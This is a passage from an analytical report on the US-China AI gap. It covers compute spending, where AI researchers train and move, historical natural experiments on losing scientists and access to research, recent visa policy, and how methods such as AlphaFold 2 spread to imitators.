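Company accounts show the shortage more directly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and training. Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $180 million on compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $192 million in the first six. With their figures scaled up to a full year, Anthropic outspent the two combined by 11 to one on all compute, but by only about seven to one on research compute.

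This is a rough guide to the national gap. Anthropic's figures come from press reports, a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of compute in both countries, and Alibaba and ByteDance, which have far more money than either start-up, don't publish comparable accounts. The American figures have also risen since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the year.

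Epoch AI takes seriously the idea that a laboratory short of compute might out-invent its richer rivals. Scarcity pushes researchers towards methods that save compute. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way for models to handle long texts using less memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A rich laboratory may be more cautious, because a risky method that fails in a giant training run wastes a lot of money.

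Kyle Chan, a China analyst, similarly told a congressional committee in April 2026 that a shortage of compute had forced Chinese companies to find algorithmic and engineering solutions. Chan cited DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories have adopted the method. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, credits this open exchange with keeping Chinese laboratories near the frontier.

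Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that laboratories with little compute invent faster than those with a lot. Its main reasons are:

- It takes compute to find out whether an idea will still work in a much larger model. One of the people who trained GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.
- Methods that reward scale are worth more to whoever has the most compute.
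- Rich laboratories can pay for the best researchers.
- OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas for how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models.

The historical list is the weakest of these. OpenAI and Google also had more money and more well-known researchers than almost anyone else, so we can't tell from their record which advantage mattered. And inventing a method can take much less compute than exploiting it. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, according to Sanderson and colleagues, less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V3. Any serious Chinese laboratory has enough compute for that today, but it might not have enough to find out which of a hundred such ideas is the next transformer.

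There may also be a selection effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods favour large scale because researchers looked for them while compute was growing quickly. Researchers who expected their compute to stay fixed would look for different methods and might find them. Chinese work on attention methods that need less compute is a small test of this, although American laboratories can read about it and use it too.

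If followers could skip the experiments that leaders have already done, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found a share of 22.6% at MiniMax, more than twice OpenAI's, but only 12.3% at Z.ai. Excluding its video models, MiniMax's share is also about 12%. Copying doesn't seem to have freed either company from doing most of its own experiments, though two companies are too few to be sure.

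The leaders can also stop publishing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that smaller developers would then improve more slowly, but would still catch up eventually if some progress remained public.

### What explains the compute

A regression that holds compute constant attributes to compute the effects of everything that works through it. Suppose talented founders raise ten times as much money as a rival and spend it all on chips. Their model scores 0.79 higher in log-odds, and the regression attributes the whole improvement to compute. It attributes none to the founders, the investors or any government that helped or hindered the purchase, nor to immigration policy if the founders were immigrants.

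Knowledge can also improve models by making larger training runs possible, and this contribution too appears in the statistics as compute. Before a company spends billions on a training run, someone has to be confident that a larger model will be better and know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large amounts of compute usable, and less because they saved compute.

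Successful companies also attract money for more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An early advantage in talent could therefore look like an advantage in compute a few years later.

Export controls and limited capital are the usual explanations for China's compute shortage, and Chan adds the quality and supply of domestic chips. Working out how much each factor contributed requires an estimate of how much compute Chinese laboratories would have had without it, which a regression on benchmark scores cannot provide. For example, if they would have had twice as much compute without export controls, the controls would account for 30% of a tenfold shortage on a logarithmic scale.

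Smuggling complicates the calculation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Without them, the shortage would have been 1.5 times as large. With 10- to 30-fold growth, the formula above implies that this would eventually add one and a half to two months to the lag.

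## Career records: where AI researchers train, work and move

Some of the company know-how measured in the MIT regression must be the skill of a company's employees. Career records are the main evidence on where those people come from. Analysts pick a group, such as researchers with papers at a leading AI conference or the people named on a company's technical papers, look up where each person studied and worked, and count the moves between countries.

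Commentators use such counts to argue, often in the same sentence, that China now trains more AI researchers, that it keeps more of those it trains, and that the United States is losing the ones it has. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, if China trained twice as many researchers and half of them still went abroad, both American and Chinese laboratories would gain people.

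### How many researchers China trains

MacroPolo (2020), a research group at the Paulson Institute, built the best-known dataset, the Global AI Talent Tracker. It sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. MacroPolo recorded where each researcher went to university and graduate school and where they worked, and used the country of their first degree as their country of origin. This is usually right, but it counts someone who grew up in China but went to college in Boston as American.

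MacroPolo repeated the exercise with authors from 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, give results from both editions:

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| At a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| At an American institution | 59% | 42% |

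An increase from 29% to nearly half in three years is strong evidence that China trains more researchers who can publish at this level. But some of the increase may have occurred because Chinese universities began to reward NeurIPS papers more generously, or because American companies stopped letting some researchers publish, which would remove them from the sample.

### How many China keeps

In 2019, 37% of the sampled authors with a first degree from China were at Chinese institutions and 56% were at American ones. In its 2022 edition, MacroPolo noted that more were staying in China, but according to Sheehan and Zhuang it gave no percentage.

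Dividing the share of authors at Chinese institutions by the share with Chinese first degrees gives a rough estimate of how many Chinese-educated researchers work in China. For 2019 the estimate is 11 ÷ 29 = 38%, very close to the true figure. For 2022 it is 28 ÷ 48 = 58%, if "nearly half" means 48%. The 2022 figure is a ceiling, because some people at Chinese institutions took their first degree elsewhere. China was therefore probably keeping or winning back well over 40% of these researchers by 2022, and perhaps more than half.

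But the same figures don't show a drop in the number working abroad. Chinese-trained researchers outside China made up about 18% of all sampled authors in 2019 and at least 20% in 2022. China was training so many more people that it could keep a larger fraction without reducing the supply to other countries. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, people with American or Chinese first degrees made up 75% of the top researchers at American institutions in the 2022 sample, up from 58% in 2019.

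DeepSeek is the usual example of a team trained entirely in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the 223 people named on the company's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. Of these, more than half (111) had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

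A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two later papers, including the one for V4, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had purely Chinese records and 80 (30%) had an American affiliation, up from 24% a year earlier. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese records, so the core of the team seems more international than the rest. If these records are right, Brookings exaggerated when it described the team as having studied entirely in China.

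The records can understate or overstate researchers' foreign experience. OpenAlex takes affiliations from published papers, so someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing anything would appear never to have left China. It can also merge people who share a name, which is common with Chinese names in the Latin alphabet. The American institutions listed for DeepSeek's authors in the 2025 study include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a fuel-cell manufacturer. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, is listed among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, which seems inconsistent with published accounts of his career. Merged records exaggerate foreign experience, so the true share who never left China could be higher than Zegart and Johnston found.

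DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so its example can't show whether China keeps more of its researchers than it did ten years ago.

### Whether the United States is losing researchers

Most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience ended up in China, which Zegart and Johnston describe as a one-way transfer of knowledge. In the 2026 update, 70% of authors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. The length of their stay in the United States made no clear difference to whether they did.

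These figures are weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to be in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese students finish American doctorates, 900 stay, and 50 of the other 100 join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's authors would include those 50 and none of the 900.

Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people in the United States. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 100 authors had a first degree from China and were at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries, a loss of a little over 2% a year. The share who stayed is close to the historical pattern, in which about 90% of Chinese students who came for doctorates stayed long term. Because the sample is small, sampling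 error alone could put the true share between about 79% and 92%.

The 100 researchers were all working or studying in America by 2019. Students who arrived later, when visas were harder to get and Chinese companies offered better jobs, may be more willing to leave. Even a few departures can also matter a great deal. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Another founded a start-up, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

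A newer dataset seems to show a much faster loss. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) uses online career profiles of more than 1.6 million technical AI workers, excluding those in China because the profiles cover them poorly. The share of the American AI workforce with first degrees from China fell from 10.6% in 2024 to 7.7% in 2025. Pal and colleagues link this drop to China's efforts to recruit its researchers back and to worsening conditions for them in the United States.

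Migration alone can hardly explain such a large fall. If the American AI workforce had stayed the same size, more than a quarter of its Chinese-trained members would have had to leave in about a year. If none had left, the workforce would have had to grow by 38%. The share also fell from 6.2% to 4.5% in France and from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore. The proportional fall was 27% in the United States and France and 29% in Singapore, although the three countries have different visa rules and different relations with China. Chinese employers may have been recruiting equally well in all three, but it seems at least as likely that the data provider changed how it finds or classifies Chinese-trained workers.

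The same dataset shows that, for the first time in years, more AI workers are moving from the United States to Europe than in the other direction. These moves hurt the American laboratories that lose researchers, but they do little to help China catch up.

### The 89% fall in migration

The most widely quoted figure on AI migration, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, with an 80% drop in the last year. Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, presented this as a possible effect of China's growing momentum, but noted that more researchers were still entering the United States than leaving.

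The 89% fall seems to refer to net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, because that is what the chart below the claim shows in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* summary. Net flow can fall this much without any fall in arrivals. For example, if arrivals stay at 1,000 while departures rise from 760 to 974, net flow falls from 240 to 26, or by 89%.

Stanford HAI puts the net flow into the United States at 26 in 2025, down from a peak of about 325 in 2022. These are probably monthly averages, since the 2025 values for every country are multiples of one-twelfth. If so, the United States gained about 310 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 in 2022. The dataset has 220,520 people in the United States, so the 2025 gain would be about 0.14% of them.

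If both percentages describe net flow, the flow was about 236 a month in 2017 and 130 in 2024. It was therefore higher in 2022 than in 2017, and the whole decline came after 2022.

The figures come from Zeki, a company that tracks 658,000 people who have contributed to AI research, data collections or models. According to Stanford HAI's notes on the method, Zeki does not cover China. A researcher who left Google for Alibaba might disappear from the data or still be counted as living in California. Arrivals from China may be missing too. The 89% fall is therefore almost no help in judging movement between the United States and China.

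Only India had an outflow similar in size to the American inflow, and by 2025 India's had shrunk to about 17 people a month. Much of the American decline may therefore reflect a change in migration from India. Yet Pal and colleagues found that the Indian-trained share of the American AI workforce rose from 15.6% to 19.0% between 2024 and 2025. Both findings could be right, because Pal and colleagues' dataset covers many ordinary software and data jobs, while Zeki looks for people with a record of new work.

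Late updates to online profiles also distort the most recent figures. Zeki assumes that people still live at their last known location until a new one appears, so its data for the latest year miss many moves in both directions, which pulls the net flow towards zero. Averaging over 12 months smooths the line but doesn't recover the missing moves, and the 2025 figure may change as people update their profiles.

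Some decline is probably real. Pal and colleagues cite data showing that student arrivals fell 46% from India and 26% from China in a year, and fewer students now would mean fewer foreign researchers in American laboratories later. But a smaller net inflow still adds to the number of researchers in the country. This and the 87 out of 100 who stayed suggest that the United States has become worse at attracting newcomers but has not yet lost large numbers of its established researchers.

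### Foreign researchers and pay

American institutions would lose a lot if researchers stopped coming from abroad. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, only 31% of researchers at American institutions had a first degree from the United States, while 27% had one from China, 11% from India and 11% from Europe. Pal and colleagues put the foreign share of top AI researchers at American institutions at 67%, close to the 69% that MacroPolo's figures imply. Both figures cover universities as well as companies, and many of these researchers may since have become American citizens.

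Foreigners earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science and mathematics, and 67% of master's degrees in AI-related software subjects. The wider AI workforce relies on foreigners less than the top tier of researchers does. People with first degrees from China or India made up about 27% of that workforce in 2025, compared with 38% of top researchers in 2019.

In Sheehan and Zhuang's study, 87 Chinese researchers had stayed in the United States. Of these, 41 worked for American companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms, and 40 were professors. The remaining six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. Three of the 87 had founded American start-ups.

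Pay is one reason for AI researchers to stay in the United States. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Ordinary software workers in India have a stronger financial reason to move there, because the pay gap is much larger. Pal and colleagues report a median salary of $12,000 in the state that includes Bengaluru, compared with $131,450 in the United States, though these figures aren't adjusted for living costs.

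The work available also affects where researchers choose to live. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, China offered few chances to do leading AI research. A Chinese researcher can now do so without moving abroad or working in a second language. If that is a major reason more are staying, easier American visas would attract only some of them.

### Why headcounts do not give months of lead

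The AI Futures Project's forecast implied that research speed rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.47. About 400 of MacroPolo's 675 authors were at American institutions in 2019, and about 75 were at Chinese ones. The ten who later moved to China equaled 2.5% of the American group and 13% of the Chinese group. By this rough calculation, their move would slow American research by about 1% and speed up Chinese research by about 6%. The effect would be smaller today because the Chinese group has grown so much.

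The calculation gives every researcher equal weight, including Yang. It also assumes that the sample captures the people who build frontier models, many of whom publish little. In 2025, industry produced more than 90% of the AI models that Stanford HAI considers notable, and developers withheld the training code for 80 out of 95. A researcher who joins OpenAI and stops publishing would disappear from the next conference sample, even if their new work was more important.

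Company papers can instead name too many people. Of the 197 authors on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 30 worked on labelling data and 17 on business and compliance. Zegart and Johnston count these people among DeepSeek's "researchers".

Citations are also a poor measure of skill. In early 2025, the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, while the median author on OpenAI's o1 safety report had 338. The averages were further apart, at 1,059 and 4,403, because a few of OpenAI's authors have very many citations. By June 2026, the median for DeepSeek's larger group of authors had risen to 681, which the Hoover Institution attributes partly to attention to DeepSeek's own papers. Those citations reflect the success of DeepSeek's models, so they can't independently explain it.

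The number of researchers is a poor guide to which countries build notable models, as Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 show:

| Country | Top AI authors and inventors | Notable models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 50 |
| India | 50,460 | None listed |
| Germany | 48,520 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 1 |
| France | 18,820 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 5 |

South Korea has about an eighth as many listed researchers as Germany but produced five notable models, while Germany produced none. In the broader data that Pal and colleagues use, Bengaluru has more than 207,000 AI professionals, over twice as many as any American city, yet no Indian company is near the frontier. Many skilled people are not enough without the chips and money to train large models.

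Researchers also move to places that already have chips and money. The consulting firm BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) calculates that countries leading in talent for a technology are 17 times more likely to lead in that technology. Talented people may create the lead, or leading companies may attract them with better pay and equipment. Many of the Chinese researchers who stayed in America moved from universities to companies between 2019 and 2025, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Separating the two effects requires more than career records, such as a natural experiment, which sometimes makes it possible.

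## Natural experiments: cutting off people and knowledge

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. It chose them for their ancestry or politics, not the quality of their departments, so some departments lost many people and others lost none. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and missed others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses both events to compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings and equipment.

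A 10% loss of scientists lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations (a unit based on how much output normally varies), and the damage persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the universities recovered.

This looks like evidence that talent matters more than compute, though that may depend on how easily a laboratory can replace what it loses. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) studied explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost only generic equipment soon recovered, but those who lost specialised equipment, built up over years for a particular purpose, produced less for a long time.

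AI chips are generic in this sense, since one Nvidia H200 is as good as another. An American laboratory that lost a data centre could order new chips, much as the bombed universities rebuilt. A Chinese laboratory can't always buy them under American export controls, so its shortage may last. Compute is also a far larger part of an AI laboratory's budget than buildings were of a chemistry department's, so a 10% cut in compute would probably do more harm.

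Most studies of this kind rely on one subtraction:

effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

The answer is right only if both groups would have changed equally without the event.

### The chemists who went to America

Many of the scientists who fled Germany went to the United States. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares American patenting in the refugees' chemical fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose 31% in the refugees' fields, and it stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

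The refugees might have chosen fields that were about to boom in America anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to plan a move. They still found a substantial increase.

Much of the gain came from researchers who were new to these fields. Counting migrants would miss this effect, because a professor who draws 20 people into a subject counts as only one person. But some of these researchers might otherwise have invented something in another field, so the gain to the whole country was probably smaller than 31%.

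Moser chose chemistry because chemists patent most of what they invent, while the government often classified physics research, according to *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014). AI is closer to wartime physics in this respect because frontier laboratories keep many of their best methods secret. A study of AI patents could therefore miss most of what an immigrant researcher contributed.

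### Visa limits and hiring abroad

American companies hire many foreign graduates on the H-1B visa, which lasts three years and can be renewed once. The law caps new visas for private companies, and the cap fell sharply in 2004. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) studied what multinationals did when they couldn't get enough visas.

Companies must file a labour application before they request a visa, so Glennon could compare how many workers each company wanted with how many it got. In years of high demand the government held a lottery, so luck decided which companies went short. After both the 2004 cut and the lotteries, companies that were short of visas hired more people in their foreign offices, mainly in China, India and Canada.

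After the 2004 visa cut, companies that depended on foreign workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates 27% more than less dependent companies did, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). The average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa rejection, and the most globalised ones hired 0.9.

These hires may not have been the people who missed out on a visa. Some who missed out may have joined a foreign rival, which would matter more for a national lead. A researcher in an American company's Beijing office still works for that company, but may later take what they learn to a Chinese one. The study also counts jobs rather than inventions, and few of the jobs were in AI research.

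### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, whose stated aim was to prevent Chinese economic espionage. In practice it pursued many academics for failing to disclose Chinese affiliations or income. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic medical research, had begun its own investigations in August 2018. The Justice Department ended the Initiative in early 2022.

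*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examined whether scientists left because of it. The study used publication records to find people with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the paper's later published version. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong also rose, from 48% to 67%, so roughly four times as many people went there in 2021 as in 2010.

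Departures rose by 75% after the Initiative began, but they had been rising for years before it. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by 6 to 7% a year until 2018 and by about 20% a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, about 1,800 people would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than did. The Initiative, better jobs in China and the pandemic could each have contributed to the difference, and the study has no comparison group that could separate their effects.

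More than 1,000 of those who left in 2021 were life scientists, so the figures mostly concern fields other than AI. But Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent AI researcher who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, also left. He announced his return to China in 2019 and became head of Peking University's AI institute.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. But the respondents were not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases would exaggerate the Initiative's harm. Only a small share of all Chinese-American scientists had actually returned to China.

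### Lost collaborators

Joint American and Chinese research in critical technologies peaked in 2019, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis by the Australian think tank ASPI. Three groups of economists and political scientists have estimated how much worsening relations harmed scientists in each country.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Between 2015–18 and 2019–21, citations to the first group's medical papers fell by about 62% on a logarithmic average, mostly because newer papers had had less time to collect citations. The second group's citations fell by about 59%, which leaves an effect of roughly 9% relative to the second group. Adjusting for other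 differences between the groups raised the effect to 10%.

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for researchers in China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) looks at both countries and dates the start of the tensions to 2016 instead of 2018.

| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
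| Jia and colleagues | American life scientists with co-authors in China | American life scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2% fewer papers, 10% fewer citations |
| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with American co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | 6% fewer citations, 9% fewer papers in top journals |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States | Other researchers in the United States | 8 to 11% lower productivity |
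| Flynn and colleagues | Researchers in China who cited American work | Researchers in China who cited British work | Little or no decline |

The two results for researchers in China measure different losses, although they seem to conflict. Aghion and colleagues studied people who lost collaborators, while Flynn and colleagues studied people who had relied on reading American work. In 2021, anyone in China could still download American papers, but coauthoring with Americans had become harder. That would explain both results, though another study with a design like Aghion's found a considerably smaller effect.

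Collaborators were hard to replace. The Chinese researchers in Aghion's study found new co-authors outside the United States, but these were less accomplished on average. Losing an American co-author reduced output by about four times as much as that person's share of the joint paper would suggest. The damage was greatest for the best researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

Aghion and colleagues calculate that researchers across China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the new restrictions, instead of 60,000. The loss in total papers was only 4%. They consider the effect modest because China's output kept growing quickly and most of its researchers had no American co-authors to lose.

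The effect on the gap between the two countries depends on which lost more. Aghion and colleagues found similar losses per researcher on each side, but more people in China had worked with Americans (146,000) than the other way round (99,000). In research fields where Jia and colleagues estimated a loss of citations ten percentage points larger, output fell about 3% more in the United States and 5% more in China, relative to other countries. The restrictions may therefore have widened the gap slightly while slowing both countries, but this comparison of fields shows only a correlation.

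All these estimates have weaknesses. The pandemic began a year after the investigations took hold and could have hurt collaborations with China more than other collaborations, although Jia and colleagues found that the decline started in 2019. Citations may also fall because people avoid citing someone under suspicion, even if the work is as good as before.

### Students who stayed away

Flynn and colleagues found the largest effect among students. They collected the public CVs of 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who entered became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead of remaining in China.

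Formal policy seems to explain only part of the fall. It began before the China Initiative, and earlier research found no rise in the visa refusal rate for Chinese students. Applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students expected hostility and chose other countries. If so, repealing a rule might not bring them back quickly.

People who post complete CVs online may differ from those who don't, and students were identified as ethnically Chinese by their names. The estimate also covers all of science and engineering, and students may be harder to discourage in AI, where American laboratories pay so well.

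### Bringing researchers back to China

China has tried to reverse the flow of talent through its Young Thousand Talents programme, which offers early-career scientists abroad generous grants to set up laboratories in China. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang evaluated the programme in *Science* in 2023, using data on 399 scientists who accepted offers between 2011 and 2013 and 73 who declined.

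Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* finds that the programme attracted good scientists but not the best. Scientists who declined its offers had published 2.9 papers a year, compared with 2.4 for those who accepted. They were also more likely to have a faculty post already (89% against 14%).

Shi and colleagues then matched the returnees with similar scientists who had stayed in academic jobs abroad. The returnees later published 27% more papers overall and 2.4 times as many last-author papers. The last author usually heads the laboratory. Among scientists with equal funding and team size, the ratio for last-author papers was 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, money and staff therefore account for about three-fifths of the returnees' advantage in last-author papers.

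Returning was still a choice, and the matching can't rule out that people went back because they had reason to expect success there. The gains were also concentrated in chemistry and the life sciences, where a young scientist needs expensive equipment and a large team. AI research has similar needs, but its main equipment is chips, which researchers in China can't always buy even with a grant. A returning AI researcher might therefore gain less from returning than a chemist would.

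### Losing access to research

The First World War split science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, if at all, and scientists held separate conferences. After the war, scientists on the Allied side boycotted those from Germany and its partners for years. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this break to estimate how much scientists depend on reading the best foreign work.

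They first measured the break using papers in 160 leading journals. Citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall disproportionately, as they should have if scientists were reading the enemy's work but refusing to cite it out of patriotism. This suggests that scientists no longer knew what the other side was doing.

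Iaria and colleagues then compared fields within a country. American biochemists had relied on frontier research from Germany and its allies, while American biologists had relied more on domestic research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Fields that had relied on foreign research also produced fewer candidates for Nobel Prizes and fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents.

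The loss came mainly from missing a small number of outstanding papers. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also suffered most. If AI works the same way, a leading laboratory could slow its rivals a good deal by keeping only its few best discoveries secret and publishing the rest.

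War disrupted science in other ways too, and some fields may have lost more people or money than others. But the result held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, who did the most weapons work, and they found that scientists in the affected fields did not die at higher rates. A bigger obstacle to applying the result today is that governments can't delay online papers as they could shipments of journals. To cut off knowledge as severely, the laboratories themselves would have to stop publishing.

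Secrecy can hinder later invention in the country that imposes it. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret, mostly in fields such as radar and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found that the affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, and that fewer later inventions built on the secret ones. The orders do seem to have kept the technology out of public view. However, officials chose inventions for their military value, so it is hard to find similar inventions that were not kept secret to compare them with.

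Fiona Murray and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which access became easier. The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to certain genetically engineered mice and placed strict conditions on their use. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the NIH to relax those conditions for academics. Compared with research on other engineered mice, work building on the DuPont mice then drew in more new researchers and covered a wider range of subjects. Scientists did not create fewer new kinds of mouse as a result.

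An open-weight model is somewhat like one of these mice, because researchers can modify and build on it. But the agreements with DuPont covered academics, who published their results, so the study can't show how much a commercial rival would have gained, which is what a company cares about when deciding whether to release its weights.

### Visa changes since 2025

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, initially for a year. Guidance issued the following month generally exempted petitions for foreign students already in the country. This exemption is important because companies told Glennon that they typically use the visa to hire foreign students from American universities.

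Glennon's estimates suggest that for every 100 workers multinationals failed to bring in, they would hire 40 to 90 abroad instead. But a lottery can block a company's most valuable recruit, whereas a company facing a fee will give up its least valuable recruits first. For a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on compute, $100,000 adds little to the cost of hiring a leading researcher. Universities and young start-ups are more likely to give up the hire.

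Policy on Chinese students has been less consistent. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some of them, including those in critical fields. By August, Trump was talking about admitting 600,000. Student arrivals from China fell, but arrivals from India fell more. Restrictions aimed at China cannot explain the Indian decline. Causes common to both countries, such as a pause in visa interviews that spring, probably explain part of the Chinese decline.

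In a paper for the Quincy Institute, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) argues that the United States could safely close itself off only if it paid to replace what foreigners now supply, such as graduate and postdoctoral labour. Simon sees little evidence of such spending on a large scale.

In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign graduates in science and technology come without an employer's sponsorship. It can't help bring back Chinese citizens working in America, because they don't need a visa to return. Its effect on AI will depend on whether people from other countries choose Beijing or Hangzhou over London or San Francisco, and language and pay may influence that choice more than visa rules.

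None of these measures has been in force long enough for the methods above to give useful estimates. A student who decided against an American doctorate in 2025 would probably not have finished it until 2030 or later.

### From papers per year to months of lead

A seven-month lead in AI is shorter than the time many scientists take to complete and publish one project. Jia and colleagues expect the damage from lost collaborations to grow, because the joint projects that nobody started would have been published later. In AI the effects could appear sooner, because experiments are shorter, but company secrecy could hide them.

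In 2019, people with first degrees from China made up 27% of top AI researchers at American institutions. If the 15% fall in doctoral entrants applied equally to AI and lasted a generation, the number of top researchers at these institutions would shrink by about 4%. American research would then slow by about 2%, or one week of progress a year, assuming as before that research speed rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.47. This estimate is rough and, like the earlier one for researchers who moved to China, gives every researcher equal weight.

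Losing access to knowledge could have a much larger effect. If Chinese laboratories lost access to American methods and slowed by 30%, as the biochemists did after 1914, they would fall about three and a half months further behind in the first year. But paper counts don't measure AI progress, and the biochemists had no equivalent of distillation.

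## Tracing studies: how methods and models spread from the leader

A leader's work reaches its rivals through published papers, employees who change jobs, open-weight releases, the outputs of its models, and the knowledge that the work succeeded. Tracing studies follow one method or model from its inventor to its imitators and date each step. They are good for measuring how fast methods and models spread, but an imitator usually has several of these routes open at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered. They also miss methods that nobody managed to copy.

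### AlphaFold 2 and o1

The clearest case comes from biology. In November 2020 Google DeepMind showed at a contest that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It did not publish the full method or the code until July 2021. By then a small team at the University of Washington had built its own system, RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. Epoch AI puts the gap between the two systems at seven months and notes that little information was public. The team couldn't run AlphaFold 2, so it had no practical way to train on the model's outputs. It had a rough outline of the design and proof that the problem was solvable.

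Epoch AI compares one laboratory's success with an approach to the first four-minute mile, because other laboratories will then put serious effort into an approach they might otherwise have dropped.

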